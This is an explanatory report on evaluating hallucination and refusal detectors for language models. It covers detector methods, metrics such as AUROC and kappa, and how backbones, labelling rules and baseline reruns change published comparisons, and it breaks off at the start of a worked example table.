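# Rerunning baselines and comparing results across papers in hallucination and refusal detection

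## What do hallucination detectors and refusal detectors do, and how are they scored?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of its answers are false, and in others it declines to do what the user asked. Research on hallucination detection and refusal detection looks for ways to spot these answers automatically. A hallucination detector scores how likely each answer is to be false or unsupported. A refusal detector scores how likely each answer is to be a refusal, or simply labels it yes or no. Developers want hallucination detectors so they can flag or withhold unreliable answers. They want refusal detectors mostly to count how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones.

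Both kinds of detector work on the output of a particular language model, called the backbone. Many hallucination detectors also use the backbone's probabilities or internal signals during generation, so a published score describes a detector paired with a specific backbone.

### Hallucination, refusal and abstention

A hallucination is an answer, or part of one, that is false or that the given source does not support. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is a hallucination. They call this error a confabulation, meaning a wrong answer that is also arbitrary because it changes with the random seed. Their method does not aim to catch a common misconception that a model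 repeats every time.

Other researchers define hallucination differently. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had annotators grade each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or entirely invented. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) considered only factual errors and treated a whole passage as hallucinated if any sentence in it was.

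A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the user asked, usually on grounds of policy or safety, such as "I can't help with that" in reply to a request for bomb-making instructions. An abstention is an answer in which the model says that it does not know or cannot tell. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing hallucination detectors, uses a question about the core temperature of the planet Kepler-186f. Answering "I don't have enough data to determine the exact temperature" is an abstention. The wording alone may not show whether an answer is a refusal or an abstention. For example, "I can't answer that" in reply to a medical question could be either.

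### What a hallucination detector reads

Li and colleagues sort detectors by how much access they need to the backbone. Black-box detectors need only its text. Grey-box detectors also need the probability it gave each token. White-box detectors need its internal states. The backbone passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called a hidden state or activation. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers.

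Eight detectors come up again and again in this literature. The table gives their original forms.

| Detector | Reads | Answers needed per question at test time | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 1, plus 20 samples | None |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 1 | None |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text alone in one version | About 10 samples | None |
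| EigenScore | Hidden states | 10 samples | None |
| HaloScope | Hidden states | 1 | None, but 100 question–answer pairs for tuning |
| MIND | Hidden states | 1 | Automatic, from Wikipedia |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | 1 | High or low semantic entropy |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 1 | True or false |

SelfCheckGPT is based on the idea that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, while invented details will vary. It samples extra answers to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the main answer against them. Manakul and colleagues describe five ways of checking. In one, a language model outputs yes or no for whether each sample supports the sentence. Each yes counts as 0 and each no as 1, and the score is the average, so a sentence supported by 5 of 20 samples scores 0.75. Another uses a natural language inference model to estimate whether each sample contradicts the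 sentence. The other three measure similarity of wording, agreement on generated quiz questions, and word frequencies across the samples.

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the backbone that generated it. For an answer of T tokens, the score is −(1/T) Σ log p, where p is the probability of each token given those before it. (Perplexity is actually the exponential of this figure, but both put answers in the same order.) Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 score 0.34, while three with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 score 0.97, so the second answer looks more suspect. Hallucination papers borrowed this score and usually cite Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, which used it as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs and poor output in summarisation and translation.

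Token probabilities mix up doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which is meant to remove the doubt about phrasing. It samples several answers, puts two answers in one cluster if each implies the other, adds up the probabilities within each cluster, and computes the entropy −Σ p log p over clusters. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two into one meaning with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version that replaces probabilities with the share of samples in each cluster, so that it works from text alone.

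EigenScore measures the same disagreement using the backbone's hidden states. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) samples ten answers and takes the hidden state of each answer's last token in a middle layer. The score is (1/K) log det(Σ + αI), where K is the number of answers, Σ is the covariance matrix of their hidden states and α is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If the answers mean much the same, their hidden states lie close together and the score is low. The original method also clips extreme activations before computing the score, to catch cases where the model is confidently and consistently wrong.

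Semantic entropy and EigenScore measure the spread of a batch of sampled answers, so the score applies to the question rather than to any one answer. The answer labeled true or false is often not in that batch.

The remaining four detectors train a classifier and differ mainly in where its training labels come from. For SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote true and false statements on several topics, fed them to the backbone one at a time and recorded the activations, according to *Truth is Universal* (2024). They then trained a network with three hidden layers to tell true from false. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) adds that they trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. The method needs labelled statements, and in its original form the backbone reads them instead of generating them.

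*HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) collects the hidden states of many unlabelled answers, subtracts the average, and finds the few directions along which the states vary most. It puts answers that lie far out along those directions into a provisional "hallucinated" group and the rest into a "truthful" group, then trains a classifier to separate the groups. It still needs a few labels, because it uses 100 held-out question–answer pairs, marked right or wrong, to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off.

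MIND, the method of Su and colleagues, creates its own training labels. It cuts off a Wikipedia article just before a randomly chosen name or other entity and has the backbone model continue the text. It labels the continuation "not a hallucination" if it begins with the right entity and "hallucination" if the entity appears nowhere in it. It then trains a small network to predict the label from the last token's state in the final layer.

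Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, wanted the benefit of semantic entropy without having to sample ten answers per question. They compute it once for a set of training questions, split the values into high and low, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the group from a single hidden state. This requires no correctness labels, unlike the accuracy probe they compare it with, which has the same design but is trained on those labels.

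### How to detect a refusal

The oldest way to detect refusals is to search each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "as an AI", and count any match as a refusal. This takes almost no compute and gives the same result on every run. But it wrongly counts "I cannot recommend this restaurant enough" as a refusal, and it misses refusals where the model changes the subject.

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using the list. People label a set of answers as refusing or complying, and researchers fit a text classifier to those labels. The classifier can detect refusals with unfamiliar wording, as long as they resemble something in the training set, and it returns a probability instead of a yes or no.

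The third option is an LLM judge, a language model that receives the question, the answer and written rules, and returns a label. Judges that grade answers for correctness often label non-answers too. The judge in OpenHalDet is also given the acceptable answers and any known wrong ones. It writes one sentence of reasoning and labels the answer "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention". *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with the labels "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse". Neither scheme separates a policy refusal from an honest "I don't know".

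### AUROC, precision, recall and kappa

Most hallucination papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every hallucinated answer is paired with every correct answer, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the hallucinated answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each hallucinated answer with each correct one makes nine pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the hallucinated answer has the higher score. The 0.9 is higher than all three correct answers' scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.4 are each below the 0.7 but above the other two. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1. Doubling every score wouldn't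 change AUROC, because it depends only on their order. HaloScope's classifier gives high values to truthful answers, and a researcher who forgot to flip such a score would get 0.22 instead of 0.78.

Computing precision and recall from a detector's scores requires a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.8, the detector above flags one answer, which is a hallucination, so precision is 1 and recall is one third. At 0.35, it flags four answers, three of them hallucinations, so precision falls to 0.75 and recall rises to 1. The same measures apply to refusal detectors, with refusals in place of hallucinations, and they suit a phrase list, which gives no scores for ranking answers.

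Some papers plot precision against recall over all thresholds and report the area under that curve. Random guessing scores roughly the share of positive cases on this measure, rather than the 0.5 it scores on AUROC. In the SelfCheckGPT test set, 73% of the sentences contain an error, so a score of 0.75 for finding those sentences would be barely better than chance, while an AUROC of 0.75 would be respectable.

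Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, either two people or a person and an LLM judge, and corrects for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two people each label the same 100 answers, each marks 30 as hallucinated, and they agree on 80. Two people marking 30% at random would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the answers, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or 0.52. The correction matters most when one label is rare. If each person marks only five answers and they never pick the same one, they agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but kappa is slightly below zero.

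### From question to score

The sotorasib question can serve to follow a test through from start to finish.

An evaluation starts with a prompt. Kossen and colleagues ask for an answer "as briefly as possible" in one setting and for a complete sentence in another, which makes answers about six times as long. Janiak and colleagues run their questions both with and without five worked examples in the prompt. The model that answers the prompt is called the backbone. The base and chat versions of one model count as two backbones because they write different answers.

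In live generation, the backbone writes the answer that the detector will judge, while under teacher forcing, researchers feed it an answer written in advance, as with SAPLMA's statements. The method of picking tokens also matters, as does the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. For the extra samples, Manakul and colleagues draw 20 at temperature 1.0, Chen and colleagues draw 10 at 0.5, and Li and colleagues draw 5 at 1.0.

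Next, a person or a program has to decide whether the answer is right. Manakul and colleagues and Su and colleagues used people, and Li and colleagues used an LLM judge. Many papers use ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "KRAS G12C". The correct sentence "The target of sotorasib is the KRAS G12C protein" has nine words, two of which match, and scores 0.36. The wrong answer "KRAS G12D" scores 0.5. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if it scores above 0.5, which would reject both. Janiak and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.3 when they apply ROUGE-L for comparison, which would accept both. Du and colleagues use BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, with a cut-off of 0.5.

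Changing a single label can change AUROC substantially. In the six-answer example, changing the label of the answer that scored 0.7 from correct to hallucinated raises AUROC from 0.78 to 1, with no change to the detector.

The detector runs only after that, and it has its own settings: which layer and token to read, what data to train on, and how to split training answers from test answers. A baseline may also run on the original code or on a reimplementation, which is new code that someone wrote from the paper's description.

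The last step is choosing a metric and deciding which answers to include in it. If the backbone outputs "I don't know" when asked what sotorasib targets, Li and colleagues drop the answer before computing AUROC, while Janiak and colleagues count it as a hallucination.

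## Why do researchers rerun earlier methods instead of copying published scores?

A published score depends on all the choices above, from the prompt to the metric. For example, a researcher who wants to compare a new detector with HaloScope has often picked a newer backbone, for which there may be no published HaloScope score. If there is one, it may be based on answers labelled by a different rule. Researchers therefore usually run the earlier method again on the new answers.

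### The original test settings

Li and colleagues looked up the original settings of the detectors in OpenHalDet. The table below gives the settings for ten detectors, with model sizes in billions of parameters. Three of these detectors have not yet been described in this report. CCS (contrast-consistent search) trains a probe on two opposite versions of a statement and rewards it for giving them probabilities that add up to one. SAR measures uncertainty over sampled answers and gives more weight to the relevant ones. ICR Probe reads how hidden states change from layer to layer.

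| Detector | Original backbones | Original test data |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | GPT-3 | Biographies written by GPT-3 |
| Semantic entropy | LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral models, about 7B to 70B | BioASQ, SQuAD, TriviaQA, SVAMP, NQ-Open |
| Semantic entropy probe | Mistral-7B, Phi-3 Mini, Llama-2-7B and 70B | BioASQ, SQuAD, TriviaQA, NQ-Open |
| EigenScore | OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B and 13B | CoQA, SQuAD, NQ |
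| SAR | OPT, LLaMA, Vicuna, LLaMA-2-chat and WizardLM models, 2.7B to 33B | CoQA, TriviaQA, SciQ, MedQA, MedMCQA |
| HaloScope | LLaMA-2-chat-7B and 13B, OPT-6.7B and 13B | TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, CoQA, TyDiQA-GP |
| MIND | GPT-J-6B, Falcon-40B, OPT-7B, three LLaMA-2 models | HELM benchmark |
| SAPLMA | OPT-6.7B, LLaMA2-7B | Short true or false statements about cities, animals, inventions and so on |
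| CCS | T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa, DeBERTa | Ten older language datasets, such as IMDB film reviews |
| ICR Probe | Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models | HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA, TriviaQA |

Few of these rows share both a backbone and a dataset. The papers on semantic entropy and its probe, which have two authors in common, overlap a good deal. EigenScore, SAR and HaloScope all have results for OPT-6.7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. But Chen and colleagues labelled the answers with ROUGE-L and Du and colleagues used BLEURT, so the same answer can count as correct in one paper and as a hallucination in the other.

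SelfCheckGPT shares no backbone or dataset with any other row. Researchers can't compare it with HaloScope by running HaloScope in SelfCheckGPT's original setting, because HaloScope needs hidden states and OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights.

Li and colleagues' full table also has rows for perplexity and two other simple baselines. These match SAR's row exactly, but Li and colleagues took all four rows from the SAR paper, so the perplexity row doesn't show the settings that Ren and colleagues used.

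### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, put this problem into a formula. They write S(d; B) for the score of detector d on benchmark B, so a detector has no score by itself. A benchmark has six parts, B = (D, p, g, L, λ, μ):

- D is the distribution of instances. An instance is an input x, an answer y, the evidence E for checking the answer, and a label ℓ.
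- p is provenance, meaning how the false answers came about. In the benchmark RAGTruth, models made the mistakes while doing an ordinary task. The makers of PsiloQA provoked mistakes by withholding the text that the model needed. Those of HaluEval had hallucinated answers generated on purpose.
- g is the unit: a whole answer, a stretch of text within it, or a single claim.
- L is the set of possible labels. HaluEval has two. RAGTruth has four, for conflicts with the source and for baseless additions, each either evident or subtle.
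- λ is the rule for assigning labels, such as a BLEURT cut-off or instructions to human annotators.
- μ is the metric.

The score is then S(d; B) = E[μ(ℓ̂, ℓ)], where ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E)). To compute it, we run the detector on an instance, convert its output into the benchmark's format, compare the result with the label, and average over D.

The conversion step Π is easy to overlook. SelfCheckGPT scores sentences, so its scores must be merged when a benchmark labels whole answers. If an answer has three sentences with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.37 and the maximum is 0.9. Li and colleagues use the average in one version of SelfCheckGPT and the maximum in another. Converting an answer score into sentence scores is harder, because the answer score doesn't show which sentence is false.

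The formula fits accuracy better than AUROC, because AUROC compares pairs of answers instead of averaging over single answers. The argument still holds for AUROC, since the pairs also come from D and their labels from λ.

Belikova and Rykov argue that two scores are directly comparable only when the benchmarks are "sufficiently compatible" in their target, unit, label set, conversion step, metric and instances. They set no threshold for "sufficiently", so an author still has to judge which differences matter. Some differences that look minor do matter. In their experiment on marked stretches of text, the same marking gets very different scores under different metrics.

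The HaloScope paper shows how much scores can depend on the dataset. Du and colleagues kept the backbone (LLaMA-2-chat-7B) and the labelling rule the same and changed the dataset. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was 0.53 on TruthfulQA and 0.73 on TriviaQA. Lexical similarity, which measures how much the sampled answers overlap in wording, beat perplexity on TriviaQA by 0.76 to 0.72. On TyDiQA-GP it fell to 0.44, worse than guessing, while perplexity rose to 0.78. A researcher who copied only the TriviaQA scores would rank these two baselines wrongly for TyDiQA-GP.

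The backbone has no symbol of its own in the formula, but it helps determine D because it generates the answers. If the detector uses token probabilities or hidden states, the backbone is also part of d. A researcher can instead run the answers through a second, open model, but Belikova and Rykov point out that this changes the signal and want authors to report it.

Human labels make it even harder to move a benchmark to newer models. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores, partly on RAGTruth. Annotators had labelled answers from six models, and answers from a newer model would have had no labels. So Agnimo and colleagues used only the existing answers from three small open models among the six, the newest of which was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They fed each answer back into the model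 that had written it, by teacher forcing, to recover the token probabilities.

When several parts of an experiment change at once, readers can't tell which one changed the score. HaloScope has an AUROC of 0.79 on TruthfulQA in its own paper but 0.63 in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025), which used a newer backbone (LLaMA-3.1-8B) and labels from GPT-4o.

### Four ways to get a baseline score

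An author can copy the score from the earlier paper, run the official code on the new backbone, reimplement the method from its description, or use a shared library.

Copying a published score requires no new experiments, and it preserves the work of the people who know the method best, including their tuning. It is safe if the answers, labels, test split, metric and backbone are all the same. A different test split alone can change the score. Du and colleagues tested on a quarter of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, or about 204. If half of the answers were false, an AUROC of 0.79 on that many questions would have a standard error of about 0.03. A copied score and a new one from a different quarter could therefore differ by several points by chance.

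Readers can't always tell whether a paper copied its baseline scores or reran the methods. *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (2025) gives scores for HaloScope and SelfCheckGPT on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, using Llama2-7B-chat. All four match Du and colleagues' scores to two decimal places. They could have been copied, or they could come from an exact rerun with the same code and data. This matters because the paper's reported 3.78-point gap on TruthfulQA means little unless the new method was tested on the same questions with the same labels.

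Running the official code on a new backbone keeps the original implementation, including details the paper left out, and means every detector is tested on the same answers. But the original settings may not suit the new backbone. A layer that works well in one model may work poorly in another with a different number of layers. Du and colleagues ran all their baselines on identical test data with the default settings from each paper. This is a common and reasonable policy, but those defaults suited other backbones, while authors normally tune their own method on the new one. Rerunning baselines also takes a lot of work. Li and colleagues note that detectors often need their own data preparation and signal-extraction code, and the work grows with every backbone and dataset.

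Reimplementing a method from its description gives an author full control of the prompts, answers and hidden states, but the description may be incomplete or the author may misread it. A poor reimplementation lowers the baseline's score and makes the new method look better, and a reader who sees only the final table can't tell that this happened.

Researchers can check their rewritten code by testing it in a setting where published scores exist. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) does this in out-of-distribution detection, a neighbouring field that looks for inputs unlike the training data. Its authors rewrote every baseline and mixed in no published scores. Before comparing anything, they checked their code against OpenOOD v1.5, a public benchmark with scores for six of the baselines on a backbone used in both the paper and OpenOOD. Four methods agreed to within 0.02 AUROC on one group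 of test sets. A fifth, KL-Matching, came out 1.3 to 1.5 points low because the authors had estimated part of the method from the training data, while OpenOOD used the validation data. They left out the sixth comparison because OpenOOD runs a different version of that method.

Such a check needs a shared backbone, and the table of original settings shows that hallucination researchers seldom have a current one. They can still run their code once on an old model, such as OPT-6.7B, before moving to a new one.

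With a shared library, researchers don't each have to reimplement earlier methods. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced a Python library that gives many uncertainty methods the same interface and works with open models from the Hugging Face platform. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, built a benchmark on it because they found the field fragmented and many studies impossible to compare. The library generates the answers, token probabilities and extra samples once, and every method uses the same ones. OpenHalDet has a similar design and also stores hidden states for probes to use.

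One limit is coverage, since the 29 methods that Vashurin and colleagues list include only two of the eight detectors introduced earlier, perplexity and semantic entropy. An author with a new probe would still have had to run HaloScope, MIND and SAPLMA some other way.

Another limit is that everyone who uses a library inherits its choices. If its version of semantic entropy differs from the one in the original paper, a dozen studies can agree with one another and all be wrong about the original method. Agnimo and colleagues guarded against this with steps that others could copy. They ran LM-Polygraph without modifying any method, recorded the exact version of the code, and took the formulas in their appendix from that code instead of from the original papers. They also warn that such libraries make scores comparable but don't make them valid. If the correctness labels are poor, the scores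 can still be compared, but they only measure how well each method predicts those poor labels.

### A paper that refuses to copy scores

In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about where their baseline scores come from. They train image question-answering models to hallucinate less rather than building a detector, but they face the same problem comparing results across papers, because earlier work in their field used different judges and scoring rules.

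In one study, researchers evaluated all eleven earlier methods themselves under one protocol instead of copying published scores. An appendix lists each method's backbone and source. For three methods, they loaded a public checkpoint, a trained model released by its authors, and repeated only the answering and scoring. They trained six others themselves by following the published recipes and marked these "reproduced", so readers who distrust reproductions can see which scores to treat with more caution. The remaining two methods change how a model picks its words and need no training.

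The eleven earlier methods run on four different backbones, none of which is Qwen3.5-9B, the main backbone for DreamRealm, so Cui and colleagues warn that this part of their table does not rank methods on the same backbone. On HallusionBench, a test of 1,129 questions, DreamRealm reaches 78.2% accuracy and the best earlier method 68.5%, a gap of 9.7 points. But Qwen3.5-9B scores 71.0% without extra training, which is higher than all eleven. About 2.5 points of the gap therefore come from the choice of backbone, and training added the other 7.3.

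Three of the earlier methods in the table and one version of DreamRealm all use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which allows a closer comparison. Among these four, DreamRealm's lead on HallusionBench shrinks to 3.9 points. It has the best result on three of the seven measures, and one of the three earlier methods has the best result on each of the other four. This comparison somewhat disadvantages DreamRealm, because Cui and colleagues built the training data from the mistakes of Qwen3.5-9B and expect the method to work best on a model's own mistakes. Still, DreamRealm on Qwen3.5-9B beat all eleven earlier methods on six of the seven measures.

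## How much do the correctness labels and the metric change a detector's score?

With the same backbone, answers and detector, changing the labelling rule can move AUROC by more than 25 points.

### The same answers under two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* tests this directly. Janiak and colleagues used two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and took 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. For each question, each model generated one answer at temperature 0.1 to be judged, and ten more at temperature 1.0 for the detectors that need samples. The researchers then labelled every judged answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

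They tested six detectors, three of which are new to this report. LN-entropy averages the per-token improbability of the ten samples. LogDet resembles EigenScore but uses the hidden states of a single answer. eRank, which they adapted for this purpose, estimates how many directions those hidden states spread over. The table gives the AUROCs on NQ-Open without worked examples in the prompt. In the last row, the score is the length of the answer, and longer answers count as more suspect.

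| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Change in points | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | −26.8 | 0.709 | 0.700 | −0.9 |
| LN-entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | −7.3 | 0.521 | 0.605 | +8.4 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | −10.7 | 0.778 | 0.742 | −3.6 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | −20.4 | 0.816 | 0.686 | −13.0 |
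| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | −24.7 | 0.825 | 0.632 | −19.3 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | −12.0 | 0.511 | 0.515 | +0.4 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | −30.0 | 0.834 | 0.616 | −21.8 |

For Mistral, eRank ranks first among the six detectors and semantic entropy fourth with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy ranks first with the judge's labels. The labels would therefore change which baseline a researcher tries to beat.

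Perplexity with Mistral has the largest fall of the six, 26.8 AUROC points, or 31.5% of the old score. Janiak and colleagues report this fall as 45.9% because they divided the difference by the new score. In another table they divided by the old score, so the drop in eRank's average with Llama, from 0.765 to 0.638, is given as 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in the other. Reporting drops in AUROC points avoids this confusion because it doesn't require choosing a score to divide by.

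Over the three question sets, AUROC fell in 28 of the 36 comparisons and rose in eight, seven of them with Llama. On TriviaQA, for example, semantic entropy with Llama rose from 0.769 to 0.832. The paper's conclusion that all methods drop steeply is therefore too strong.

The labels differ most for Mistral. Under ROUGE-L, 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers are correct, compared with 39.0% under the judge. At least 31% of the answers, more than 1,100, are therefore correct under the judge but hallucinations under ROUGE-L. Areas under the precision–recall curve also can't be meaningfully compared between the two sets of labels, because random guessing would score about 0.92 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.61 with the judge's.

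Adding worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap. The examples had very short answers, such as "Paris" and "Seven", and with them in the prompt, Mistral's answers looked more like the reference answers. Under ROUGE-L, 20.9% of Mistral's answers counted as correct, and the drop in the perplexity detector's score shrank to 17.2 points.

### Checking both labellers against people

Janiak and colleagues asked three annotators to label 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The annotators agreed well (kappa 0.80). The table compares the two automatic labellers with the annotators, treating "hallucination" as the positive class. The counts in the last two columns were calculated from the published figures.

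| Labeller | Precision | Recall | Kappa | Answers flagged | Flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.72 | 91 | 24 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.14 | 167 | 100 |

The annotators found 70 hallucinations, and each labeller missed only three. Almost all of ROUGE-L's errors were correct answers that it marked as false.

The paper's text partly contradicts this. In the preprint of *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues write that ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations, the reverse of what their table shows. They corrected one paragraph in the published EMNLP version, but the next paragraph still mentions ROUGE's "high precision". The table is more trustworthy because its precision, recall and kappa are all consistent with the same counts.

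Janiak and colleagues also chose the 200 answers to include many cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the sample isn't random. An appendix is wrong to describe the whole set as disagreements, because two labellers who always disagreed could not both have caught 67 of the same 70 hallucinations. In every disagreement one labeller must be wrong, so a sample like this overstates their combined error rate on ordinary answers. The sample is better evidence about which labeller to trust when they disagree. By the counts above, the annotators sided with the judge in at least 79% of disagreements.

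Replacing ROUGE with another similarity measure did not help. Janiak and colleagues also compared BLEU, BERTScore, SummaC and UniEval with the judge's labels on all three question sets. When the prompts had no worked examples, ROUGE was better than the other four at separating answers the judge labelled correct from those it labelled incorrect, for both backbones.

### Length as a baseline

For both backbones in the NQ-Open table, answer length beats all six detectors under ROUGE-L labels but ranks fifth out of seven under the judge's labels.

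ROUGE-L explains much of this. Janiak and colleagues give the example "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", where the reference answer is just "1813". Only one of the twelve words matches, so the score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer is labelled a hallucination. A correct answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1) against a one-word reference, so at a cut-off of 0.3, any answer of six words or more is labelled a hallucination. A detector that rates short answers as more likely to be correct will do well against such labels, even if its scores are unrelated to factual accuracy.

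Some published detectors' scores correlate with answer length. EigenScore's correlation was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, while semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. In another experiment, duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers added no information but raised AUROC under ROUGE-L labels on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repeats.

Length still has some value with better labels. With worked examples in the prompt and labels from the judge, the average length of the ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral over the three question sets, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy, 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama, average length had 0.721, below semantic entropy at 0.773 and perplexity at 0.784. A new detector should at least beat this baseline, which takes almost no compute once the samples exist.

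How well length identifies false answers also depends on the prompt. When Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, false answers were on average more than twice as long as correct ones. When they asked for long answers, both kinds had almost the same average length, so length could no longer separate them. Accuracy fell from 69.7% with concise answers to 60.4% with long ones. They take this as evidence that length contributes to hallucination, though a longer answer also contains more statements that can be wrong.

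### Why some label errors change the ranking

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested whether such effects go beyond one pair of labelling rules. They ran eight detectors with four backbones on four question sets and labelled the answers in seven ways. The detectors' AUROCs and ranking both changed with the labelling rule. Baselines that measured only length were competitive under rules based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under two rules that used a language model to compare the answer with the reference.

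The ROUGE cut-off also affects the labels. Santilli and colleagues found published evaluations that used cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0. In their own tests, a poor cut-off could give nearly every answer the same label, and the best cut-off varied between question sets.

Label errors don't always change how detectors rank, and some algebra shows when they do. Let A be a detector's true AUROC. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that are really hallucinations, and b the share of answers labelled as hallucinations that are really correct. Assume for now that the errors are independent of the detector, so wrongly labelled hallucinations have the same distribution of scores as other hallucinations, and likewise for correct answers.

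The observed AUROC comes from pairs in which the first answer is labelled as a hallucination and the second as correct. There are four cases:

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The first answer scores higher with probability A.
- Only the label "correct" is wrong, with probability a(1 − b). Both answers are hallucinations, so the first scores higher half the time.
- Only the label "hallucination" is wrong, with probability (1 − a)b. Both answers are correct, so again it is half the time.
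- Both labels are wrong, with probability ab. The pair is the wrong way round, and the first answer scores higher with probability 1 − A.

Multiplying each probability by its outcome and adding up the results gives

observed − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5).

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, the factor 1 − a − b is 0.7. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 then scores 0.71, and one with 0.70 scores 0.64. Both scores move towards 0.5, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 7. The better detector still scores higher, as it does for any two detectors as long as a + b is less than 1.

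Santilli and colleagues add up the same four cases in Appendix C of their paper but don't simplify the sum. They call a the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. These rates are usually shares of the truly false or truly correct answers, but here they are shares of the answers with a given label. Their condition for keeping the ranking, (1 − a)(1 − b) > ab, is the same as a + b < 1. In the main text they call the observed AUROC "unbiased" when errors are independent, but in the appendix they correctly describe it as biased towards 0.5, so these errors can change the scores even when they don't change the ranking.

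*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula, observed = A(1 − 2p) + p, for labels that flip at random with probability p. It agrees with the one above when half the answers are hallucinations, because a and b then both equal p. When the classes are unequal, label noise can lower the score much more. Suppose 90% of answers are hallucinations and 10% of labels flip. Half the answers labelled correct are then hallucinations, so a is 0.5, while b is only about 0.01. A true AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.65, while the simpler formula would give 0.74.

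The 200 answers that Janiak and colleagues checked by hand show that ROUGE-L's errors are not independent of the detectors. In that sample, 1 − a − b is about 0.31 for ROUGE-L and 0.71 for the judge. If the errors were independent, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would get 0.59 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.71 with the judge's. The sample had a high share of disagreements, so the exact figures don't apply to the full set of answers. But worse labels should still have lowered the detectors' scores on Mistral's answers, and on NQ-Open all six detectors scored higher with ROUGE-L labels than with the judge's. ROUGE-L and the detectors must therefore have been responding to some of the same properties of the answers.

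A small invented example shows how shared errors can reverse a ranking. Six answers have the following lengths, scores from a detector, and labels from a word-overlap rule that favours short answers:

| Answer | Truth | Words | Detector's score | Word-overlap label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
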